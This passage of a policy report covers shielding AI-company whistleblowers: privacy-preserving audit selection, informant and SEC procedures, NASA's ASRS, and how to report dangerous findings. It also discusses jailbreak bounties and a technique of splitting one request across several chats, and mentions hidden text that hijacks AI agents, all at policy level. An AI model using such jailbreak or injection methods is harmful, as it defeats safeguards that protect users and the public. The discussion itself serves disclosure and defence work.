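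These limits are averages, so they can hide bad cases. An auditor could ignore all reports nine times in ten and openly act on them the tenth time, exposing one reporter in ten, and still meet the guarantee with δ at 0.1. Neither method that Richter and Kusner compare is that crude, but a regulator should ask how much the employer could learn from the most revealing audit as well as from a typical one.

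### Why randomised response fails

An auditor that always visits the company with the most reports barely protects the people who report. If ten companies have no reports, each has a 10% chance of a visit. One report about the engineer's company raises its chance to 100%.

The obvious remedy is a version of randomised response, in which the auditor sometimes follows the reports and otherwise picks a company at random. If the auditor follows the reports with probability *q*, the engineer's report raises the company's chance of a visit from 10% to

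*q* + (1 − *q*)/10 = 10% + 0.9*q*.

For δ = 0.1, the increase can be at most ten percentage points, so *q* can be at most one-ninth. The auditor then visits the wrong company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it chose at random. Even 80% is optimistic, because under a setting that Richter and Kusner prove safe for any number of audits, the auditor visits the wrong company 89% of the time.

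More reports don't make the auditor more likely to follow them. Even if one company has 100 reports and the others have none, the auditor follows the reports only one time in nine.

### Adding noise to the counts

Richter and Kusner's alternative is to put the randomness into the counts:

1. The auditor keeps a separate counter for each company.
2. Each month, the auditor enters the new reports, and each counter gives the company's total plus a random error.
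3. The auditor visits the company with the highest noisy total.
4. That company's counter restarts from zero with new random errors.

The engineer's report goes into only one counter. The auditor's choices depend only on what the counters show, so the transcript can't reveal more about the report than that counter does.

The difficult part is choosing the errors. If each month's error were independent of the last, anyone who saw enough months could average the errors away, and the auditor would need much larger errors to prevent it. The counter therefore reuses old errors. Each month's error is a new random draw, plus half of last month's draw, plus three-eighths of the one before, then five-sixteenths, and so on. The required size of each draw, measured by its standard deviation, is

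σ = *M* / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and *M*² is the sum of the squares of those weights (1, ½, ⅜ and so on), with one weight for each of the *T* months. *M* grows only as fast as the square root of log *T*, so long periods cost little. With δ at 0.1, σ is 6.3 reports for 100 months and 7.2 for 1,000. Stronger protection is expensive, since halving δ to 0.05 roughly doubles the noise. The old draws also add up. If a company has gone 100 months without a visit, its total has a typical error of about ten reports.

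In their first simulation, Richter and Kusner gave one company a lead in reports while the others had none. With five companies, 100 months and δ at 0.1, their noise settings imply that the auditor would pick the wrong company this often:

| Leader's lead, in reports | Randomised response | Noisy counters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 78% |
| 8 | 80% | 57% |
| 16 | 80% | 32% |
| 32 | 80% | 4% |

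Guessing at random would also be wrong 80% of the time. Noisy counters are clearly better once one company has far more reports than the others, but they barely help when it leads by one report. The simulation also used a very cautious setting for randomised response. With the other setting that Richter and Kusner prove safe, randomised response would be wrong 78% of the time, which matches the noisy counters when the lead is one.

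A second simulation followed 50 companies through 1,000 audits. One company averaged one report per step, and the others averaged 0.2 each. The noisy counters did nearly as well as always auditing the company with the most reports, while randomised response did much worse. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits to test either method on.

### One report about one of six companies

In the second simulation, about 11 reports arrived between audits. AI companies are unlikely to produce nearly that many. If each of six companies attracted ten serious safety reports a year and the auditor visited one company a month, a typical company would have about five reports waiting, and a lead of 32 would hardly ever occur.

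The engineer may also be the only person who reports. Under the guarantee, a single report has a probability of at most δ of changing the transcript. If δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the audits go ahead exactly as if the engineer had never reported. No algorithm that meets the guarantee can avoid this limit. An engineer who takes a serious risk to warn of a dangerous model might reasonably think the chance of changing the audits is too small to justify it.

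Under the model, the auditor could create more targets by treating each team or product as a separate target. But if the auditor audited the cyberattack team, the company could infer that any report probably came from one of six people. Richter and Kusner warn that their guarantee does not protect against such narrow audits, or against leaks from access logs.

Each extra report from the same person also weakens the protection. If the engineer files five, the limit on the employer's gain rises fivefold, so an employer that began at 50:50 could guess correctly up to 75% of the time. To keep the gain to five percentage points, the auditor would have to set δ to 0.02 and use about five times as much noise. The auditor could instead use linkable ring signatures to count each person only once.

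That would also help against sabotage. The algorithm gives every report equal weight, whether it is a detailed account of a failed test or a vague complaint. Anyone as persistent as the two people who flooded the SEC with tips could therefore choose what the auditor investigates.

The auditor has to be trustworthy too, since it holds the true counts and probably the reports. If a hostile actor steals them, the noise in the transcript protects nobody. The auditor must also follow the algorithm even when a report seems urgent. If a report warned that a model due out in two weeks could help attack a power grid, few auditors would let a random number decide whether to investigate. But if the auditor overrides the algorithm, the sudden visit suggests that somebody reported.

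### What the auditor asks for

An auditor whose first request is for the cyberattack results can expose the engineer, even if the visit itself is perfectly random. Richter and Kusner's transcript records which company the auditor visits, but not what happens there.

The labour inspectors' methods would help auditors of AI companies hide a tip. Suppose a company has 200 files of safety test results and an auditor always asks for 20 at random. Each file has a 10% chance of being requested. If the auditor makes sure to include a file named in a tip, its chance rises to 100%, so when the company sees the request, it can multiply its odds that someone reported that file by ten. If the auditor always asks for all 200, the request reveals nothing about the tip. Copying 200 digital files is hardly more work than copying 20, whereas a factory inspector can't examine every machine.

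Reading the files closely takes longer, and the auditor's follow-up questions can reveal what the auditor already knew. If the engineer's report quoted a particular jailbreak, the auditor should not mention it unless it also appears in the files. The auditor could instead run its own attacks on the model and might find the same weakness independently, which would give it evidence it could show the company. If those attacks failed, it would have to drop the matter or use the engineer's example.

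Interviews can also single out the staff who talk. An auditor could avoid this by speaking privately to all six members of the test team for about the same time and asking each the same questions.

### Visiting every company

With so few companies, the auditor could visit all of them. Suppose it visits six companies in a fixed rotation, one a month. The reports don't affect the schedule, so δ is 0 and the transcript reveals nothing about them, however many the engineer sends. A report would wait three months on average, and never more than six. If the auditor instead picked a company at random each month, the average wait would be between five and six months, with an 11% chance that the auditor wouldn't visit the reported company in any of the next 12 visits.

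A fixed schedule lets companies prepare. According to the ILO's training module, factories with advance notice may borrow safety equipment from other firms, and an AI company could put off an embarrassing test until the auditors had gone. The auditor could vary the dates and add surprise visits, as long as it chose when to visit without looking at the reports. Once inside, it could still use the reports to decide which of the 200 files to read most carefully.

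A schedule is no use for a model that comes out in two weeks. In an emergency, the auditor could run a blitz, visiting all six companies in the same week. Each would suspect that somebody had reported something, but not that the report was about them. If the auditor sometimes did this without a tip, that suspicion would be weaker. Noisy counters seem better suited to a regulator with hundreds of targets, such as the businesses that use AI to screen job applicants. That regulator could not visit everyone, and complaints made by many people would soon stand out.

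Regular outside audits of the largest AI companies may be about to start. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review whether they have kept the agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

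An auditor who is always around could hide a tip better than any algorithm, because they could ask about last month's cyberattack test without making a special visit that might arouse suspicion. But the company will choose and presumably pay its auditor, and could replace one who asked too many awkward questions. None of the published commitments mentions reports from staff, so an engineer who approached the auditor would have to rely on a contract between the auditor and the engineer's own employer.

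## How do police, regulators and aviation protect their informants?

A regulator usually has to question the person who sent a warning to check it properly, and may learn their name. Police forces and financial regulators routinely work this way and have developed rules to limit who else can find out the name.

### Two files and a false name

British law calls a police informant a "covert human intelligence source". Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, each source must have a handler, an officer who deals with them day to day and looks after their safety. A second officer oversees how the police use the source. Only people who need to know the source's identity may see records that reveal it.

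The police register the source under a pseudonym. One file links the pseudonym to the real name, and very few officers can open it. A separate file contains what the source has said. Detectives normally see only the handler's written reports, so they don't know the name and can't accidentally reveal it in an interview.

Before a report leaves the handler's unit, a police officer *sanitises* it by removing anything that could identify the source. The officer also grades the source as reliable, untested or unreliable, and records whether the source knows the information first-hand. This helps a detective decide how much weight to give a report from someone they will never meet.

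Suppose one of the six engineers who ran the cyberattack test tells a handler: "At Tuesday's review, the head of safety told us to record run 14 as a pass." The handler might write that a company has recorded at least one failed cyberattack test as a pass, and that the source knows this first-hand. An anonymous credential could show only that the engineer works at the company, but a handler can also ask how the test worked and why run 14 failed. The inspector who receives this sanitised report doesn't know which run to look for, but the handler can suggest a broad set of files to request.

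Police handlers often work with the same source for years and learn how often that source is right. An AI insider may report only once, so the handler would probably grade them "untested". The handler would also need to know enough about AI to spot a mistake or a lie. A new AI regulator with a dozen staff might have only one such person, who would also have to work on the investigation.

### When a court wants the name

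American courts usually let the government keep an informer's name secret, under the *informer privilege*. The Supreme Court set limits on the privilege in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957). An informer, called John Doe in court papers, had driven Albert Roviaro to collect a packet of heroin while a policeman hid in the car's boot. Doe was the only other person who took part, and he later told police that he had never seen Roviaro before. The government refused to name him, and the Supreme Court overturned Roviaro's conviction because Doe's evidence might have helped the defence.

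The Court requires judges to weigh, in each case, the public's interest in protecting informers against the defendant's need to prepare a defence. In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), it let police withhold the name of an informer whose only role was to give them grounds for an arrest.

An engineer who tells a regulator where to find a falsified test record is more like the informer in *McCray*, because the record can prove the case without the engineer. If the case depends on what a manager told the engineer in private, the engineer becomes a witness and the defence will probably learn their name. The privilege belongs to the government, so an engineer can't stop officials from giving it up.

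A court may override an agency's promise to keep an informant's role secret, even a firm promise from the police. In one extreme case, Nicola Gobbo, a barrister in Melbourne, defended gangland suspects while secretly informing on some of them to Victoria Police. The police had promised to keep her role secret and believed she would almost certainly be killed if it came out. In 2018 Australia's High Court nevertheless allowed prosecutors to tell her convicted clients about it, because the police had so badly corrupted their trials.

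### Anonymous to the SEC, known to a lawyer

The SEC, the US financial regulator, can reward an anonymous tip sent through a lawyer. The process has five steps:

1. The engineer shows the lawyer proof of identity and signs the SEC's form under penalty of perjury.
2. The lawyer checks the form, keeps the signed original and sends the SEC a copy without the name.
3. The SEC sends any questions to the lawyer, who passes on the engineer's answers.
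4. If the SEC suspects that the engineer knowingly lied, it can demand the signed form, and the lawyer has seven days to produce it.
5. The engineer must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays a reward.

The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money the authorities collect if the penalties exceed $1 million. It removes names and other identifying details from the decisions it publishes. But it can share an informant's identity with some other authorities, such as the Justice Department, and may have to give it to a defendant in a public case.

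Beri and Baker, who recommend a similar route for an AI whistleblower office, note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Most rewards are for tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give a success rate, but an engineer can't count on the money. Claims can also take years. One anonymous claimant went to court in 2015 after waiting three years for even a preliminary decision.

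The SEC enforces securities law, so the engineer would have to show something like the company misleading investors about a failed safety test. If the company described the danger honestly and released the model anyway, the SEC would probably have no case and no penalty to share with the engineer.

### The executive who recognised the handwriting

The SEC has exposed a source by accident. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that an SEC lawyer had shown a whistleblower's notebook to an executive during an investigation of Pipeline Trading Systems, a company that ran a stock-trading platform. The notebook contained notes on trades, calls and meetings, and the executive recognised the handwriting.

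As in the Reality Winner case, showing someone the original gave them a clue to the source. Typing out the notes would have hidden the handwriting, although the executive might still have guessed who attended those meetings. The SEC could also have tried to get the same facts from the company's records first.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because an agency may never learn that an employer identified its source. The Pipeline case became public only because a newspaper reported it.

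### What a lawyer can keep secret

A lawyer can help even if the engineer never sends a report. *Lawyer-client privilege* generally prevents an employer or a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence to get legal advice. The engineer can therefore describe the cyberattack test and find out whether hiding the result was illegal before deciding what to do.

The privilege doesn't cover advice sought to commit a crime or fraud. Giving a lawyer a copy of a company file doesn't make the file privileged, and taking the file may break the engineer's contract. The company's lawyers represent the company, so the engineer needs a separate lawyer.

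American courts also don't usually treat a client's name as privileged. The federal appeals court that covers California made an exception in *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), where a lawyer had sent the tax authorities a cheque on behalf of clients he refused to name. The court ruled that he could keep their names secret because naming them would have revealed why they had sought his advice. Later decisions have read that ruling narrowly. An engineer who plans to report through a lawyer should ask at the first meeting what would happen if the company demanded the engineer's name in court.

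Good lawyers are expensive, but some nonprofits represent whistleblowers for free. The lawyer Mark Zaid and John Tye, a former US State Department official and whistleblower, founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017. It represented Frances Haugen, who copied thousands of internal Facebook files and went public in 2021. For her case, the group hired three law firms, a public relations firm, and temporary staff who blacked out sensitive details in the documents for Congress. It depends on donations, and in 2024 it spent about $2.1 million but took in $1.4 million, so it could not support many cases as large as Haugen's at once.

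### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a programme that promised pilots anonymity and limited immunity if they reported safety problems, but few did. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, explain that pilots didn't trust the agency that could punish them to run the programme fairly. The FAA had faced the same problem in the late 1960s with a scheme for reporting near-collisions.

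The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and soon averaged about 400 reports a month. Both programmes promised anonymity and immunity, so the change in who received the reports was probably the main reason for the difference, although NASA also hired experienced pilots and controllers to read the reports and gave the industry seats on an advisory committee.

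### From a named report to an anonymous one

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
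3. Two analysts read every other report within five working days. If they find an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without identifying the pilot.
4. An analyst may phone the pilot to ask for more detail.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the pilot or anyone else named in it.
6. Some reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

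The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous later. NASA can question the pilot for a short time, as a police handler would question an informant. After that, NASA no longer has the pilot's name, so it can't leak it or hand it over.

The FAA promises not to use ASRS reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it learns of a broken rule in some other way, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they broke the rule unintentionally, committed no other violation in the previous five years, and sent NASA a report within ten days, which the stamped strip proves.

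NASA generally receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In one example from 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might not see in bad weather.

The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality, after handling about 1.8 million reports. If NASA would have learned of every breach, finding none in 1.8 million reports suggests, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 600,000. But this is the agencies' own count, and it wouldn't include cases where an airline read a published report and correctly guessed which of its pilots had written it.

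People in aviation still fear how others might use safety information. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order protecting certain information that industry groups share voluntarily, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

### Seventy-five nuclear plants

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered copying ASRS. It commissioned the study by Finlayson and Ims, who thought the idea was feasible but saw two difficulties that a version for AI labs would also have.

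Finlayson and Ims suggested removing the names of the plant and its owner from nuclear plant reports, as well as the name of the person who sent the report, because anyone who knew which plant a report came from might be able to work out who had sent it. There were only 75 operating nuclear plants, and the same people worked at the same plant every day. In aviation, tens of thousands of flights took off daily, with different crews in different places.

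The other difficulty was giving workers a reason to report. Immunity was valuable to pilots because the FAA could punish them, but the NRC usually punished the company that owned a plant, so immunity offered a worker very little. Finlayson and Ims suggested giving plants some leniency if their staff reported often, so that managers would have a reason to encourage reporting. The aerospace company they worked for later drew up detailed specifications, which *Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System. Final evaluation results* summarises, but the NRC doesn't appear to have built the system.

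The NRC takes reports from individual workers through its allegation programme. A panel of staff reviews each allegation and decides whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the plant's owner to look into the problem and reply. Asking the owner saves inspectors' time, but the employer then learns that somebody has complained. NRC staff are supposed to avoid this option if the question could reveal who complained.

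The NRC warns workers that it can't guarantee to keep their names secret. It may have to reveal a name to deal with an urgent danger, comply with a court order or pursue deliberate wrongdoing. If a worker says the company punished them for raising a concern, the NRC will normally have to name the worker to investigate. An AI regulator would normally have to do the same for an engineer who wanted it to investigate their dismissal.

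### What could an AI body copy?

An AI reporting body could copy most of NASA's procedure. It could be separate from the companies and the regulator, question an insider briefly, and then return the record of their name without keeping a copy. A stamped receipt could help an engineer show that they had reported a danger before the company dismissed them. The engineer would have to store the receipt somewhere safe, because an employer who found it could also use it to prove that they had made the report.

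An AI version of ASRS would be harder to staff. NASA doesn't let ASRS analysts have ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines, but it can recruit from a large pool of retired pilots, controllers and mechanics. Few people who understand the latest AI models have retired, and many who have left a leading company still own its shares or have close friends there.

The body should also tell insiders in advance which reports it will pass on with a name. NASA's exception for crimes causes little trouble in aviation, where most reports describe honest mistakes. An engineer at an AI lab, however, might want to report that managers had lied to the government about a test, which could be a crime. Under NASA's rule, that engineer would lose their anonymity because the report was serious.

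NASA's method also works best when nobody is trying to hide the problem. An airport has little reason to deny that a painted sign is hard to see, so NASA can destroy the report once it has sent the alert. But an AI company that had concealed a test result might deny it. A regulator would then need evidence, and might wish the receiver had kept the original report and a way to reach the engineer.

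### A taxiway and a test team

The hardest part is removing enough detail to hide the source. Suppose that 300 flights a day pass the painted "X" in Los Angeles. If NASA removes the date and the airline, a report from the past month could have come from any of 9,000 flights. NASA can still tell the airport which sign to repaint, because the useful detail is about the place rather than the pilot.

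Suppose six AI companies each have a six-person team that tests models for cyberattacks, and an engineer on one team reports that their company hid a failed test. If the reporting body removes the company's name, an outsider has 36 suspects, but the company will recognise its own test and have only six. To protect the engineer from the company, the body would also have to remove the details that make the test recognisable. The regulator would then know only that some company may have hidden some result.

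The number of reports NASA receives also helps protect the people who file them. NASA can combine several accounts of the same event into one record, and an airline that sees an alert has little reason to connect it with a particular employee. An AI body that received five reports a month could combine very few. If it published an alert the week after an argument at one company, people there would probably guess who had reported the problem.

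NASA's approach would work much better for problems that AI companies share. Suppose several companies use the same software to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and an engineer discovers that it misses an obvious kind of attack. The body could describe the fault in full and warn every company that uses the software. Hundreds of people might have noticed the fault, and nobody would need to know which company the warning came from to fix it. Over time, such reports could also show which testing mistakes were common across the industry, as ASRS has done for flying.

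When only six people know about a result, a handler or lawyer is more useful than a public database, because they can keep the full account private and help a regulator find the same evidence in the company's files. But the engineer who reports the result has to trust that person with their own name and a description of a working attack.

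## How can a dangerous finding be reported without spreading it?

A handler or lawyer who receives a full account of a cyberattack test has to keep both the engineer's name and the details of the attack secret. A thief who copies an anonymous report can still use the jailbreak in it, and spies and criminals have good reason to target any channel known to collect such reports.

### The companies' case for secrecy

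Some findings stay dangerous for longer than others. A jailbreak is useful to an attacker until the company blocks it. A flaw in popular software can stay useful for years, because many people are slow to install the fix. If a model has written usable instructions for a biological weapon, no patch can make those instructions harmless. A description of how a company guards its model's weights could help a thief steal them, and the company could never get every copy back.

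Anthropic tries to limit these risks when it works with outsiders. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic gives its list of harmful biology questions only to people it has accepted into the program, presumably because even the questions suggest which knowledge matters. Participants may not describe the filters they are trying to beat, since that would help others beat them.

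A company also can't control how well a receiver guards a report. A new regulator or a small nonprofit may be much easier to break into than an AI lab. And confidentiality can make companies more willing to show unreleased models to outside testers. If one tester posted a working attack online, the next might get less access.

There is a strong case for keeping the attack itself secret, but a much weaker one for concealing that managers skipped a test or misdescribed its result. Disclosing this would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. However, the same confidentiality agreement usually covers both the attack and what the managers did.

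### Leaving out the recipe

The simplest precaution is to say that a dangerous capability exists without explaining how to reproduce it. The engineer can choose how much to include:

| What the report says | How a regulator could check it | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed a cyberattack test in September | Ask the company for its September results | A hint that the model is worth attacking |
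| It failed when testers split one request across several chats | Have its own testers try similar tricks | A method to start from |
| The exact prompts and the model's answers | Rerun the prompts in minutes | A working attack, until someone blocks it |

The first version is enough for a regulator that can demand the company's files and trusts them to be complete. A journalist can't demand files, so they need another way to check. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* says the story drew on eight people familiar with the testing, including someone who had tested the o3 model, and that METR corroborated it. Reporters could compare these people's accounts of dates and deadlines without seeing any dangerous prompts.

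A claim about the model itself is harder to check this way. An engineer could demonstrate a jailbreak on a harmless question that the model normally refuses, but companies often put extra filters around biology, and a jailbreak that gets the model to swear may not get past them. Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that get detailed answers to its harmful questions. A regulator would be right to want similar evidence before delaying a release.

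Cryptography offers a partial answer. The engineer can send the regulator only a *hash* of the test results, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long file. If the regulator later gets the results from the company and computes the same hash, it knows that the engineer had this exact file and that the company has not altered it since.

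The hash could also expose the engineer. If the company had given each reader a slightly different copy and then saw the hash, it could work out whose copy matched. The engineer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it, but then has to come back and supply the number before the regulator can make the comparison.

### Telling people in stages

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company that makes the software privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. The wait is usually 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, because the researchers will publish the details whether or not it has fixed the flaw.

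An insider whose company is hiding the problem would have to change the order. They could first write to a regulator, describing the danger in general terms and asking for a secure way to send the rest. A technical expert there would then receive the jailbreak and test it. The regulator could tell the company enough to fix it, and tell the public once the fix was in place. The insider could also see whether the regulator handled the first message properly before trusting it with the second. But each message takes time and gives somebody another chance to notice the insider.

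The details of some dangers are never safe to publish. Instructions for a weapon remain dangerous, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after its maker releases a safer version. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on a rival's model. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find a security flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) suggests a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

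Companies may also leave out the last stage, publication. People in Anthropic's jailbreak programme need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. There is a real security reason for this, since an old jailbreak may suggest a new one. But with no deadline for publication, Anthropic alone decides whether the public ever hears of the jailbreak.

### Who can open the report

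A secure drop system encrypts a report on the way to its receiver, but someone has to read it when it arrives. If the report contains hazardous material, the engineer would want to know who will read it, whether anyone has vetted them, and whether they will open the file on a computer that never goes online. Having a single expert read the report minimizes the risk of leaks, but that expert could misjudge it or fail to act on it.

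Saunders suggested sending the concern to every director, a regulator and a technical expert at once, which avoids that problem. But if the concern includes a working attack, this creates a dozen copies that could be stolen. The engineer could instead send the warning to everyone and the attack only to the expert, and tell the others who has it.

Splitting the key is another way to avoid relying on one person. Suppose three officials each hold part of the key and any two can open the file. If each has a 5% chance of losing their part to a thief, and these chances are independent, the thief has a 0.7% chance of getting enough to read the report. If each official held the whole key, the chance would be 14%. Requiring all three parts would protect better against theft, but if each official is unavailable one day in ten, nobody could open an urgent warning on 27% of days. Requiring any two lowers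 that to 3%. The protection ends once two officials open the file, because a thief then needs to break into only one computer.

Receivers can also limit the damage by deleting reports quickly, but a regulator may need the evidence for months. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the jailbreak once an expert has tested it, and keep the hash and a signed note of the result. The regulator would then have to get evidence for any later case from the company's own files.

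### Secure government rooms

Some governments already have suitable places for reporting the most sensitive findings. American officials read secret intelligence in guarded rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Visitors leave their phones outside, and the building's design makes eavesdropping difficult.

Such a room could make a finding easier to check as well as more secure. An engineer may not know whether a model's answer about a pathogen would work, and testing it by experiment would be reckless. A government specialist with access to classified research might be able to tell by reading the answer.

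The engineer would probably have to give up anonymity to go in, since guards check identities and record visits. The engineer could send the report from outside instead, but it would need protection on the way. Officials might also classify their findings, and then be unable to tell the public, or even the engineer, whether the warning was right.

California had no special office for AI reports of this kind when the Institute for Law & AI commented on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The institute suggested a designated government hotline or office to handle sensitive disclosures securely. It argued that this would also benefit companies, which would know that officials were handling their business information properly.

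### Asking an expert a general question

Some insiders who have seen something worrying aren't ready to report it. They want to know whether an independent expert would be worried too, but describing what they saw could break their contract. The nonprofit AIWI runs a free service for them called Third Opinion.

The insider sends a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify the company. In an example from AIWI's *Third Opinion*, Tom notices that his lab doesn't publish its model evaluations. He opens the service through Tor and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI's staff talk to him on an anonymous call and help him turn this into questions an expert can answer usefully, such as what should determine whether a lab publishes and what other leading labs have done. They find suitable researchers, who must agree to keep the question confidential before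 they see it. Tom gets their answers about three weeks later and can send further questions.

The engineer with the cyberattack result might ask when a company should count a success that required a jailbreak as a failed test. If three experts say "always", the engineer has a better reason to take the risk of reporting. If they say it depends on how hard the jailbreak was, the engineer may decide to raise the result with colleagues first. *Launching Third Opinion*, the post that announced the service, gives the example of the OpenAI exit agreements, where an employee could have asked what non-disparagement terms are normal in Silicon Valley.

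AIWI asks people to consider whether a knowledgeable teammate reading the question could tell who wrote it. This is a good test, but a strict one. The six people who ran the cyberattack test might all recognise a question about jailbreaks and failed tests, while a question vague enough to pass would get a vaguer answer. The experts are also judging a hypothetical case, and can't check whether the engineer has described the situation fairly.

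The service runs on GlobaLeaks, and AIWI deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity. AIWI acknowledges that a court could force it to hand over anything it hasn't yet deleted, which is one reason it tells people to leave out confidential details. Anyone who still wants to act after hearing from the experts can ask AIWI to introduce them to a lawyer or support group, where they can discuss those details under legal privilege. AIWI can then introduce the experts to the lawyers where the law allows, so the lawyers don't have to judge a model evaluation on their own.

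AIWI doesn't appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion. The closest available figures come from The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in all industries. Its publication *2025* reports 556 requests for support that year, more than three times as many as in 2024, and direct help for 79 people. About 11% of its cases were in technology and AI, according to its *Whistleblowers & AI*. If that share applies to the 79, the network helped eight or nine people from the whole technology sector.

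### What outside red-teamers risk

Red-teamers from outside a company often have the most hazardous information, because they found the attack themselves. Those hired to test an unreleased model usually sign a confidentiality agreement and hope for more work. OpenAI keeps a network of such testers and chooses among them for each job, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A company annoyed with a tester could stop offering work, and the tester would find it very hard to prove retaliation.

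Using many outside testers is still better than using none. OpenAI's wide range of testers helped it earn the top score for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But a company that picks its testers can pick agreeable ones. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR may also have made staff more cautious about what they tell testers.

Independent red-teamers test released models through ordinary accounts, which the company can close. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost access this way at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures had his account suspended repeatedly, without warning or explanation. New accounts cost money, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. Researchers who depend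 on the same account for other work have a strong reason to choose research less likely to get it closed. Some researchers also believed it was easier to get into OpenAI's researcher access programme if they knew somebody there.

These accounts come from the paper's writers and their colleagues, who had an interest in the outcome. The writers acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It may overstate the problem, but it may also understate it, because it leaves out everyone who was too worried to do the research.

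### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would give them a fair appeal if it did. Universities or nonprofits could decide which researchers to admit, so that a company couldn't favour the ones it liked.

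Criminals might claim to be researchers, so the proposal would judge people by what they did. Anyone who published a working attack before the agreed date, or stole users' data while testing, would lose the protection. Someone other than the company would have to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith.

Even a generous safe harbour can't stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues' proposal is about released models, so it doesn't free a hired red-teamer from a contract covering an unreleased one. A researcher who applies for access or appeals against a ban usually has to say who they are, so a safe harbour protects people who are willing to be identified.

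According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven companies in the 2024 study gave researchers comprehensive protection. OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to cover some model safety research after reading a draft of the study. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find flaws, published a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith AI research and waives any terms of service that would get in the way, but doesn't expressly promise to leave researchers' accounts open. The statement also covers only research that the tester reports to the company, so someone who took a finding straight to a regulator might have no protection.

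Anthropic says in its May 2026 rules for security researchers that it won't take legal action against those who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Longpre and colleagues had criticised the same kind of discretion two years earlier. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead.

Companies have made more progress in paying for findings. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal scheme to pay outsiders for safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public scheme for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent. The scheme excludes jailbreaks, the most dangerous of which OpenAI handles privately. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000.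 Applicants must give their name and affiliation and sign a confidentiality agreement.

Secrecy is easy to defend when a jailbreak concerns biological weapons, but a red-teamer who reported one and then watched the company release the model unchanged would be in a difficult position. Anthropic's published rules for its own programme include no exception for telling a regulator, though the agreement participants sign may contain one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, but California's SB 53 left contractors out of its whistleblower rules.

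### When the law lets insiders share trade secrets

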